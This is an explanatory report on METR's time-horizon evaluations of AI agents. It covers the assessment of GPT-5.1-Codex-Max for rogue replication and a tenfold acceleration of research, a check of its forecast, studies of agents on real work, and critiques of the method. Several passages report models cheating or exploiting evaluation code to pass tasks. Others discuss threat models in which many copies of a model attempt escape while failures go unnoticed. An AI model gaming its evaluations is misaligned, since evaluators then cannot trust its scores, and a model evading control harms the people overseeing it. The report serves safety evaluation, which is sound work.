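METR took the second approach when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. This time it considered only rogue replication and a tenfold acceleration of AI research. It left out sabotage inside the company because it had struggled to decide which kinds to include, and because a convincing answer might require working much more closely with the developer.

The model's 50% horizon was about two hours and 42 minutes, with a confidence interval from 75 minutes to five hours and 50 minutes. METR then estimated the longest horizon that OpenAI might plausibly reach in the following six months. It resampled its data many times, as it does for its error bars. For each resample, it estimated the model's horizon and the past growth rate of OpenAI's horizons, then projected the horizon forward at that rate. It started each projection 60 days before the release,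 in case OpenAI already had an equally capable model by then. For each date, METR took the value that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded. For April 2026, that value was 13 hours and 25 minutes, about five times the measured horizon.

METR thought most other ways of extending the trend would also give an upper bound below 20 hours. It then had to explain why even a 20-hour horizon would not be dangerous. A model with that horizon would still fail half the tasks that take a skilled engineer 20 hours, such as recreating an old video game just by playing it. If reliability didn't improve much, the model's 80% horizon would be about a quarter as long, so it would fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks.

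METR argued that a model this unreliable was unlikely to make AI research ten times as fast, because people would have to check its work. If checking code took a tenth as long as writing it, an engineer could work at most ten times as fast, even if the model produced the code instantly. METR expected checking to take longer than that in at least some areas, so a tenfold acceleration would require agents that worked almost without supervision.

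METR argued that rogue replication would require a model to carry out much more complex operations while fraud investigators and the police were trying to stop it. METR had also found that agents usually do worse in messy real situations than on its tasks. Agents that completed hour-long programming tasks had made catastrophic errors when running a vending machine.

METR had some direct evidence about tasks of around 20 hours. It gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an earlier version of it two such projects: a program that tells people when and where to stargaze, and a text-based adventure game. They failed all five attempts at each, as GPT-5 had. But GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon under three hours, and METR's claim was about models with much longer ones.

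### Where the danger level came from

The 20-hour figure rests on judgement, since no one had tested experimentally what horizon a model needs for rogue replication or for a tenfold acceleration of research. METR's 2024 threshold had been one hour, and a year and a half later it considered 20 hours acceptable. The two figures are consistent because the first was very cautious and METR had since watched people use much better agents without disaster. Still, a company that relies on such judgements could keep raising the threshold as its models approach it.

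The right level also depends on how many chances a model gets. METR treated a high failure rate as protection, which makes sense if one failed attempt alerts the authorities. If thousands of copies could try to escape and most failures went unnoticed, even a low success rate might be enough for one to get out. Anthropic's 2023 rule allowed for this by counting one success in ten as a pass.

METR also recalculated the horizon under less favourable assumptions. It had scored 14 attempts as failures because the model had cheated, and it had found seven tasks with faults that might have made the model fail unfairly. Counting the cheating as success and removing the faulty tasks raised the horizon to about five hours and 15 minutes. METR considered this still far from concerning, but it applied its forecast only to the lower figure. The same proportional growth from the higher figure would give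 an upper bound of about 26 hours in April 2026, above the 20 hours that METR had defended.

A horizon near the danger level would also have been hard to measure. METR estimated the longest horizon its task suite could measure by combining the best result any agent had achieved on each task. This composite agent had a horizon of only about ten hours, or 15.5 hours without the faulty tasks, even though choosing the best results afterwards made it look better than any real agent.

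### How the forecast turned out

The closest available comparison with the April forecast is GPT-5.4. Its horizon was 5.7 hours, or 13 hours counting successes that exploited the test's code, according to Smith's AI-generated news article, *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*. Both figures are below METR's bound of 13 hours and 25 minutes, the second only slightly.

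METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the model's horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR's method assumes that OpenAI had a model this capable 60 days earlier, which would be late April. If cheating counted as failure, that model would also have been below the bound.

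The forecast therefore held, at least when cheating counts as failure. This was a fairly easy test, because METR had chosen a bound that it expected to hold 39 times out of 40. METR had also switched to a larger task suite in the meantime, and the public results don't show what OpenAI's best internal model could do in April. The measured time horizon rose from two hours and 42 minutes in November to 11.3 hours in late June. That is about two doublings in seven months, twice the pace of the original trend of one doubling every seven months. By then, the result depended far more on how METR treated cheating than on uncertainty about the trend.

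### What METR had to take on trust

METR's conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max depended on statements from OpenAI that METR assumed were true without verifying them. Some were the same as for GPT-5. OpenAI also stated that it didn't rely on the model for critical safety work or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. If either statement had been wrong, the model might have had easy opportunities for sabotage that METR didn't know about. METR's argument also depends on the 20-hour bound, which outside readers can't fully check because some of the supporting information from OpenAI is confidential.

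The schedule left little time to investigate further. METR received an early version of the model on 4 November and a second three days later. On 11 November OpenAI told METR that the second version was final. The next day OpenAI reported a bug that might have affected the results and recommended rerunning the tests. METR collected its main results after that warning and sent OpenAI a draft of its report on 14 November. METR examined the model's reasoning in only 81 attempts, some by the earlier version, and hoped to cover all its main attempts in future evaluations.

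OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential information, and it said that it had not changed its conclusions or tone in response to their review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

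### Whether the results changed a release

Both assessments found the risk to be low, so neither gave OpenAI a reason to delay or restrict a model. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max mentions no change to the release. METR's *Evaluation reports* and a list in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* together show ten evaluations that METR carried out in partnership with developers between March 2023 and November 2025. These partnerships gave developers outside evidence about their models without giving METR a say in release decisions.

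Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was far enough below a threshold. They had to consider any outside findings. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, which the company's leaders could accept or reject under the oversight of a board committee. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, were the first models under its new framework, and the advisory group decided that neither had reached any of the first-level thresholds.

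The thresholds could still affect a release. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could help a novice create a biological weapon, but it couldn't confidently rule this out, so it treated the model as having crossed the threshold and turned on the corresponding safeguards. If a company applied the same caution to autonomy, it could change a release just because an evaluator couldn't show that the model was safely below the limit.

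After these two assessments, METR announced in late 2025 that it would work with AI companies to regularly assess each company's overall risk of losing control of AI, instead of focusing on a single model. It planned to combine the results into public assessments of the whole industry.

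## Tests of whether the results hold for real work (2025–2026)

METR's argument that a 20-hour horizon would still be safe relied partly on its finding that agents do worse in messy real situations than on its tasks. The finding also matters to employers who want to know what a ten-hour horizon means for office work. On its time-horizon page, METR calls its tasks much "cleaner" than real economically valuable work, which tends to involve other people and goals that a program can't check.

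Automatic scoring may make models look more capable of real work than they are. In METR's *Time horizon limitations*, Thomas Kwa points out that developers can use any automatically scored task for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts. Models therefore get a lot of practice at this kind of work. To avoid overestimating their real-world ability, METR would have to write scored tasks that are more realistic than the companies' own training tasks, which is hard.

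Kwa also describes a possible selection bias. Like most benchmark writers, METR mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. Tasks chosen this way could show faster progress than a random sample of people's work.

### How much messiness matters

Kwa and colleagues looked for the effect of messiness in their own task suite. They listed 16 features that are common in real work and rare in benchmarks, such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent is working. They then gave each HCAST and RE-Bench task one point for every feature it had. The average task scored 3.2, and none scored above eight. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between nine and 15.

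Messy tasks may also be longer, so the researchers separated the two effects. For each task, they took the models' actual success rate and subtracted the rate predicted from the task's length. The difference fell by about eight percentage points for each extra point of messiness. By that estimate, agents that complete 60% of tasks with three messiness points would complete about 44% of equally long tasks with five.

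This effect is large, but it was measured over a narrow range of messiness. No task in the suite was as messy as writing a research paper, so the estimate can't show how agents would do on one. The researchers also found that agents had improved about as quickly on the messier half of the tasks as on the cleaner half, with no sign of a plateau. If that holds for messier work too, the time horizon overstates what agents can do today but may still give roughly the right rate of progress. Most of the later studies address either how much agents can do today or how fast they are improving.

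### Code that passes its tests

A program can check whether code works more easily than whether other programmers would want to keep it. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared the two standards on 18 real issues from open-source software projects. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, which has about 8 million lines of code, and three from hypothesis, which has about 100,000. Human maintainers had already resolved the issues, taking 20 minutes to four hours on each and 1.3 hours on average. METR picked issues for which the maintainers had also written tests.

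An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet then tried the same issues. METR ran the maintainers' tests on the agent's code and separately reviewed the code by hand, which it calls holistic scoring. The agent passed the tests in 38% of its attempts, but none of its changes was ready to merge into the project's main code. Even when the code worked, the agent had often written too few tests of its own, left out documentation or broken the project's formatting rules.

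METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to repair a change that had passed the tests, which is a third of the average time for doing the whole job. The agent's work therefore had some value, but less than the time horizon implies, because METR calculates it by counting a pass as a complete replacement for the person's work.

The 38% figure came from one model on 18 issues and had a margin of error of about 19 points. Some of the faults look like the spurious failures described in METR's elicitation guidelines. For instance, a better prompt might get an agent to follow formatting rules without making it better at programming.

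METR did a larger study in March 2026 with newer agents, and this time asked the projects' own maintainers to judge. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real bug reports. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, so METR compared the agents with that rate instead of with 100%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, according to METR's *Notes*.

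Halving the success rate can shorten an agent's time horizon by much more than half. If maintainers reject half of the code changes that pass the tests, at every task length, an agent has to pass the tests every time to get half of its work accepted. Its 50% horizon for acceptable code would then shrink to the length of tasks whose tests it almost never fails.

The agents in this study had only one try, however, whereas a human contributor whose change isn't good enough normally gets comments from a maintainer and submits a better version. METR therefore presents the result as a warning against reading benchmark scores naively, and acknowledges that human feedback or more elicitation could make the agents more useful.

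### Developers with and without AI

All these studies tested agents working alone, whereas most programmers work alongside them. In July 2025, METR published a randomised trial of how much AI tools help experienced developers. The 16 participants had contributed to large open-source projects for about five years on average. They supplied 246 issues that they would have worked on anyway, most of which needed an hour or two. METR randomly decided for each issue whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

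METR randomly assigned issues, rather than developers, to be done with or without AI, so it could compare each developer's work under both conditions. This prevented differences in speed between developers who liked AI and those who didn't from distorting the result.

The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and even after finishing, they believed it had cut their time by 20%.

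Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of about an hour refers to the working time of someone new to the code, so it may not conflict with this result as much as it seems to. When METR compared outsiders with the maintainers of its own software, the outsiders took five to 18 times as long, which means a maintainer could do an hour of an outsider's work in three to 12 minutes. The developers in the trial also maintained the code they were changing, and they accepted less than half of what the AI produced. Reading and correcting its suggestions could easily take longer than the few minutes it saved them.

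The trial is good evidence about the tools and developers it studied. It doesn't show that AI slowed down programmers in general, because newcomers to a project have much more to gain from help with unfamiliar code.

### Why METR had to change the trial

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original developers now took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included a small slowdown. In its progress report for December 2025 to February 2026, METR still judged that recent models materially speed up developers, because the raw figures probably understated the effect.

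The problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Others joined but withheld some tasks because they expected AI to speed them up, and 30% to 50% of participants told METR they had done this. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. Over all ten, AI saves a quarter of the time. If the developer submits only the five that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will find no saving.

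Timing each task had also become difficult, because many developers were running agents on several tasks at once. If someone starts three tasks at nine o'clock and finishes them all at noon, each took three hours by the clock but only one hour of the person's day. Clock time therefore makes AI look three times slower than it was. People at AI companies now work this way on a large scale. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the total running time of agents in the company's research organisation overtook human working time only in June 2026. By mid-August it had reached 3.1 eight-hour agent days for every human working day.

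METR has been changing the trial and looking for alternatives. One alternative is to read the records of what agents did and estimate how long a person would have needed to do the same work. Amy Deng, a METR researcher, tried this on 5,305 records of METR staff using Claude Code, to find an upper limit on the productivity gain. The method can only give an upper limit because people hand over the tasks that suit an agent best, including some they wouldn't otherwise have done.

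Kwa explains in METR's note why nobody can yet calculate the speed-up from the time horizon, although doing so would be much simpler. A researcher would first need to know how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and writing code themselves when they do a task of a given length with an agent of a given horizon. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of automation. If an agent needs help half as often, the remaining failures will probably be more complicated, and each will take a person longer to sort out.

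### Horizons outside software engineering

Programming is also unusual because it happens entirely in text and the computer reports many mistakes immediately. In 2025 METR used existing benchmarks to estimate time horizons in other areas, including mathematics, science questions, using a computer by looking at the screen, and driving.

The horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software. Those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models were poor at seeing what was on the screen. Physical work is harder still. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, compared with around two hours or more for METR's software tasks. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

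Growth rates differed less between fields than time horizons did. METR found exponential growth in most of the fields, although self-driving improved more slowly than the rest. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, a gap of about 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If horizons in both fields double every seven months, computer use would reach any given horizon three to four years after software did.

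This evidence has limitations. METR had to estimate how long most of these tasks take people, whereas for its own suite it had paid people to do them. The choice of benchmarks may also favour steady trends, since researchers lose interest in a benchmark on which every model scores zero year after year.

The idea of a horizon doesn't apply to some collections of tasks. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark consists of freelance programming jobs with their original prices. A job's price should roughly indicate how many hours of work it involves, but OpenAI found no relationship between price and a model's chance of success. Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why. If success doesn't fall as tasks get longer, there is no particular length at which it reaches 50%, so a horizon fitted to the results would be meaningless.

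The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured time horizons for cybersecurity using its own hacking challenges. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months, close to the seven months METR originally found.

AISI later found that a higher token limit made the recent trend about 60% steeper, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third. The similarity between trends in different fields therefore depends partly on how many tokens evaluators let the models use.

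### Success rates inside OpenAI

AI companies have more direct evidence, because they can look at how their own staff use agents. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to review its researchers' sessions with coding agents. The classifier estimated how long each task would have taken a person and assessed whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

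Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 for both short and long tasks. But a researcher had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, whereas METR's agents get no such help.

In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition allows a researcher to step in and correct the work, so a system could meet it even if its time horizon, as METR measures it, were much shorter than a few days.

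OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published on 18 November, estimated how often agents succeed without any intervention. These are the figures as given in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The type of work mattered at least as much as its length. Without help, agents completed 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems between August and mid-October, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. The other 75% would include any task that an agent completed after one correction from a researcher, so Udinmwen (2026) overstated the failures in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* by reporting that agents failed all of them.

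OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents between March and October, so the figures don't isolate the change in ability. As people learn what agents are good at, they may stop giving them unsuitable work, which raises the success rate even if the agents stay the same. Or they may respond to better agents by giving them harder problems of the same length, which hides some of the improvement. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks.

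OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. The researchers evidently find agents very useful, even though the agents fail to finish most multi-hour tasks alone. But the developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down, so answers like these can't replace a measurement.

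### Naam's argument that the charts are wrong

The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used the company data to criticize forecasts based on METR's trend. Naam compared the 80% horizons implied by work inside OpenAI and Google with those METR's measurements would suggest for the same models. The METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's, which came from the documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model.

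Naam also compared the companies' internal figures with an estimate for the best models available on 1 September 2026. That estimate put the 80% horizon at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google.

Naam attributes the gap to the kind of task that evaluators use. If a program must be able to score every task, the collection will lean towards clear-cut problems and away from messy real work, even within computer science. Naam credits METR with understanding this and trying to fix it, and Kinniment and colleagues added tasks without automatic scoring the day before Naam's essay appeared. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

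One reply is that METR never measured the long horizons in this comparison. Its suite can't give reliable figures above 16 hours, so forecasters estimated the horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Any error in that conversion carries over into Naam's ratios. METR's direct measurements are also imprecise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from one hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. But the top of that interval is about 11 times the bottom, and Naam's smallest ratio is 33, so imprecision is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

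The companies' figures are also an imperfect measure of ability. Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and the time each task would have taken a person is an AI classifier's estimate, not a measurement. An unassisted success rate may understate ability, because a researcher might interrupt an agent that would eventually have found its own mistake.

Another objection is that some of the delegated tasks may be impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that doesn't exist, or to make an idea work that never could. For most of METR's tasks, a successful human attempt shows that the task is possible, but nobody checks everyday requests in this way. A few impossible tasks can have a huge effect on an 80% horizon. Take a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours and an 80% horizon of two hours, and suppose that 15% of the tasks at every length are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all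 tasks, it has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones:

0.80 / 0.85 ≈ 0.94

On METR's curve, with a steepness of β = 0.6, the model reaches 94% only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less, so its 80% horizon would fall from two hours to 24 minutes. Its 50% horizon would fall only from ten hours to about six and a half. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, the model would have no 80% horizon.

Naam's choice of the 80% level therefore matters a great deal, as OpenAI's published success rates show. METR's formula can be fitted to the two figures for each month by treating the tasks in each band as if they all had the band's middle length, about 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours:

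| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizons are close to Naam's 12 minutes and hardly grow, which supports the claim that reliability inside OpenAI has improved slowly. But the 50% horizon doubles about every five months, somewhat faster than METR's original trend. These are rough calculations from two data points per month. The 80% figures also extrapolate from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes, so OpenAI's actual results for short tasks could be quite different.

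Still, the company data fit the pattern in the earlier studies at the 50% success level, where the time horizon is much shorter on real work than on benchmarks but grows at a similar rate. They don't fit it at 80%. If a researcher is going to check everything an agent does, the 50% figure is more useful, and progress by that measure has been fast. A company that wants to leave agents unsupervised needs a success rate of at least 80%, and for that purpose Naam is probably right that forecasts based on METR's trend are too optimistic.

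## The task suite runs short of hard tasks (January–May 2026)

METR can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours because its suite contains so few tasks that long. It had tried to prevent this in January 2026 by releasing Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The update added 73 HCAST tasks that had passed METR's quality checks too late for the 2025 paper, removed 15 tasks, and changed the instructions, scoring or human times of another 53, leaving 102 unchanged. The tasks METR removed or changed generally had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or a loophole that let agents pass without doing the work.

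The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the error bars for the strongest models. The top of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks, one fewer than in the original suite. The times for the other 26 were estimates.

METR re-measured 14 of the 33 models it had tested on the original suite. These are some of the 50% horizons, in minutes:

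| Model | Original suite | Larger suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR moved to new evaluation software at the same time, but that explains only a small part of these changes. Most came from the tasks and from chance.

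### Why new tasks changed the trend

The older models' horizons fell and the newer models' rose, which made the trend steeper. The doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR hadn't re-measured GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and used the old figures for those models in both calculations.

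From the first GPT-4 to GPT-5, the measured horizon grew faster on the larger suite than on the original. OpenAI released the two models 877 days apart. On the original suite, the horizon grew from 5.4 to 138 minutes, which is 4.7 doublings, or one every 188 days. On the larger suite, it grew from 3.5 to 214 minutes, which is 5.9 doublings, or one every 148 days.

Both calculations used the same models, but the difficulty of the tasks at each length changed between them. A weak model's horizon depends mostly on tasks of a few minutes, and a strong model's on tasks of several hours. Adding short tasks that AI systems find unusually hard therefore lowers the old models' horizons, and adding long tasks that they find unusually easy raises the new models' horizons. METR thought its new tasks probably differed slightly in difficulty from the old ones, because it had no strict rule for choosing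 them. It considered the new suite better overall and worth the change in what it was measuring.

The new doubling time of 131 days lies just inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. This is weaker evidence that the two estimates agree than it seems, because the interval describes how much the result might vary with completely different tasks, and METR had kept many of the old ones.

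### Claude Opus 4.6

METR soon tested a model that was too strong for the new suite. On 20 February 2026, it published an estimated horizon of about 14.5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. On 3 March, it lowered the estimate to about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, after finding a mistake in its code.

The mistake involved regularisation, a common technique that penalises extreme values so that a curve doesn't follow noise in the data. METR's method is supposed to find the horizon and steepness that make the observed passes and failures most probable. METR explained in a March 2026 note by Alexander Barry that the code also subtracted a penalty equal to the square of the steepness, β². This favoured curves slightly flatter than the data supported.

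A flatter curve raises a strong model's horizon and lowers a weak model's. Most of the tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so the data mainly fix the upper part of its curve. Suppose a strong model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks. With a steepness of 0.6, its curve reaches 50% at about 10 hours. If the penalty reduces the steepness to 0.55, the curve reaches 50% at about 11.5 hours. Most of the tasks are longer than a weak model's horizon. If a weak model succeeds on 20% of 20-minute tasks, the same flattening lowers its horizon from 4 minutes to about 3.5.

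The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less. The penalty had tended to lower weak models' horizons and raise strong models' horizons, which made progress look slightly faster than it was. METR kept the penalty in the code for convenience but made it ten thousand times weaker, so it no longer has a practical effect.

Even after the correction, the top of the interval was more than 12 times the bottom. Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite was nearly saturated, meaning it had too few tasks hard enough to tell the best models apart. The suite contained 19 software engineering tasks that were estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time, and four of those reliably.

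METR needs failures as well as successes to find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%. For Opus 4.6, most of the evidence of failure on long tasks came from a handful of tasks. The suite has 79 task families, and any given family is missing from about 37% of the random samples that METR draws to calculate its intervals. If a sample lacks several of the families that Opus 4.6 fails, the model's success curve hardly falls within the suite's range and reaches 50% at task lengths far beyond that range. No task takes longer than 30 hours, so an upper limit of 66 hours extrapolates to more than twice the length of the longest task.

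The lower limit is firmer because the model's many successes on shorter tasks keep the curve from falling too early. The interval is therefore lopsided. The estimate is 2.3 times the lower limit, while the upper limit is 5.5 times the estimate.

With so little data on long tasks, results on very short ones can also affect the estimate in unexpected ways. METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. Although this only improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The few failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve, and without them it was steeper and reached 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Among the models METR tested, the edit substantially reduced the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6.

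### Claude Mythos Preview and the 16-hour limit

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon page and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Mythos Preview was the first model with a measurement in that range. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and that METR therefore doesn't give precise estimates above that length.

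With five tasks at a given length, a model's success rate at that length changes by 20 percentage points if it always passes one of them instead of always failing it. Repeating the attempts doesn't help much. Drew Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed METR's data and found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task were all passes or all failures. The figure would have been about 60% if the attempts had been independent, with the success rates METR's curve predicts. A seventh attempt at a task usually repeats the result of the first six, so METR can narrow its intervals only by adding more tasks.

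Cotra doubted that her colleagues could write enough hard tasks in time. In January 2026 she had forecast that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours as her 80th percentile. After seeing the result for Opus 4.6, she guessed that the year-end horizon would be over 100 hours, if it could be measured at all.

She also questioned whether a horizon of several weeks would mean much. Nobody can usefully split a one-hour debugging job between several people, but a one-month project may get done fastest if several people build separate parts. Most software projects that take one person many months may be collections of jobs that each take a few weeks. If so, an agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to work on projects of any size, with some copies dividing the work and others carrying it out.

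Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely. People on a large project benefit from understanding the whole of it in ways that written plans don't capture, and dividing a six-month project perfectly might take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to do far more planning and record-keeping than human teams do. A colleague suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need instead of one person. By that measure, a project that a team can easily divide would no longer count as an extremely long task.

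### Whether progress had sped up

The March 2025 paper provides a prediction to compare with these results. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, a horizon of about 50 minutes, and it found a doubling time of seven months. A year later, the best horizon should therefore have been:

50 × 2^(12/7) ≈ 164 minutes, or about 2.7 hours

The estimate for Opus 4.6 was more than four times as long. Going from 50 minutes to 12 hours in a year takes 3.8 doublings, or one about every three months. Even if the true horizon was 5.3 hours, the bottom of the interval, the horizon would have doubled about every four and a half months. METR estimated GPT-5.4's horizon that spring at 5.7 hours, which was also above the old trend.

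The result fits better with the faster trend that Kwa and colleagues found among models from 2024. At that rate, one doubling every 104 days, the prediction for February 2026 would have been about 9.5 hours.

Some critics think the intervals are too wide for comparisons like this. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was obviously the better model. But METR can compare two models more precisely than the intervals suggest, because both attempted the same tasks. The criticism is stronger for the models of 2026, because the best of them now differ on few tasks.

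### How far the estimate for Opus 4.6 could move

METR's note on modelling tested how much the 12-hour figure depended on its own choices:

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| Tasks capped at 8 hours | About 10 to 11 hours |
| Other curves | Down to about 8 hours |
| Correction for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
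| Private tasks and the correction together | 5 hours 20 minutes |

METR tried a dozen or so other ways of relating success to task length, including the Weibull curve and several methods that assume no particular formula. To compare them, it fitted each one with a model's results on one family of tasks left out, then checked how well the fit predicted those results. The best was METR's usual formula with the same steepness for every model. Estimating a separate steepness for each model had apparently added more noise than information.

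METR has published about 15% of its tasks and asked developers not to train on them. The most surprising result is that removing these tasks lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, while for most models it changes the horizon by no more than 5% to 10%. Nearly all of the difference comes from RE-Bench, the suite of machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at one of these problems, which Opus 4.5 had always failed.

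A pattern like this could mean a developer had trained its model on the answers. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at other problems that involve making a program faster or more accurate. METR suspects the drop is mainly due to the suite having so few hard tasks that a handful can change the result a lot.

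Nearly all of METR's alternatives lower the figure, though mostly to values within the original interval. They don't bring it into line with the seven-month trend. The lowest figure in the table is still about twice the 2.7 hours that the trend predicted, and METR found that neither correcting the human times nor removing the public tasks changed earlier models' 50% horizons much.

### Errors in the human times

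METR estimated from tasks completed by several people that about 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of the task's true length. The corresponding factor is four for the researchers' estimates, which supply most of the times for long tasks.

Random errors are more likely to make the longest task ratings too high than too low. A task rated at 24 hours may really take that long, or it may be a 10-hour task whose rating came out much too high, and the suite contains more 10-hour tasks than 24-hour ones. A model that completes an overrated task gets credit for a longer task than it did.

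To estimate the size of this effect, METR added extra random errors to the human times and refitted the curves. Opus 4.6's horizon grew, on average, as METR added more error. METR then extrapolated back to zero error and got a horizon of 7 hours and 38 minutes, 36% below the standard estimate. METR has little confidence in the exact size of the correction and couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

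A later re-analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), corrected the human times differently. It included people who had tried a task and failed, whom METR leaves out. Most tasks then came out longer than their ratings, and the models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%. That increase is roughly enough to offset METR's downward correction for Opus 4.6, but the two analyses used different methods and nobody has combined them.

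ErnestScribbler also included the uncertainty in the human times, which METR's intervals leave out. This widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error would matter much more. If METR's baseliners were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individual baseliners differ from each other, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too short by that factor, which shifts the line on METR's chart without changing its slope.

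This protection disappears if the error differs between short and long tasks. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, who would have finished sooner than a typical professional. The ratings for long tasks would then be too low relative to those for short tasks. Recent models would have advanced further than the chart shows, and the true doubling time would be shorter. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more information about who did which task, and asked METR for it.

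### Whether longer tasks are harder for AI

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI system by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption. They estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems, then fitted a curve, called a spline, to show how difficulty depends on human time. The curve could bend to fit the data but could never slope downwards, so longer tasks could not come out easier on average.

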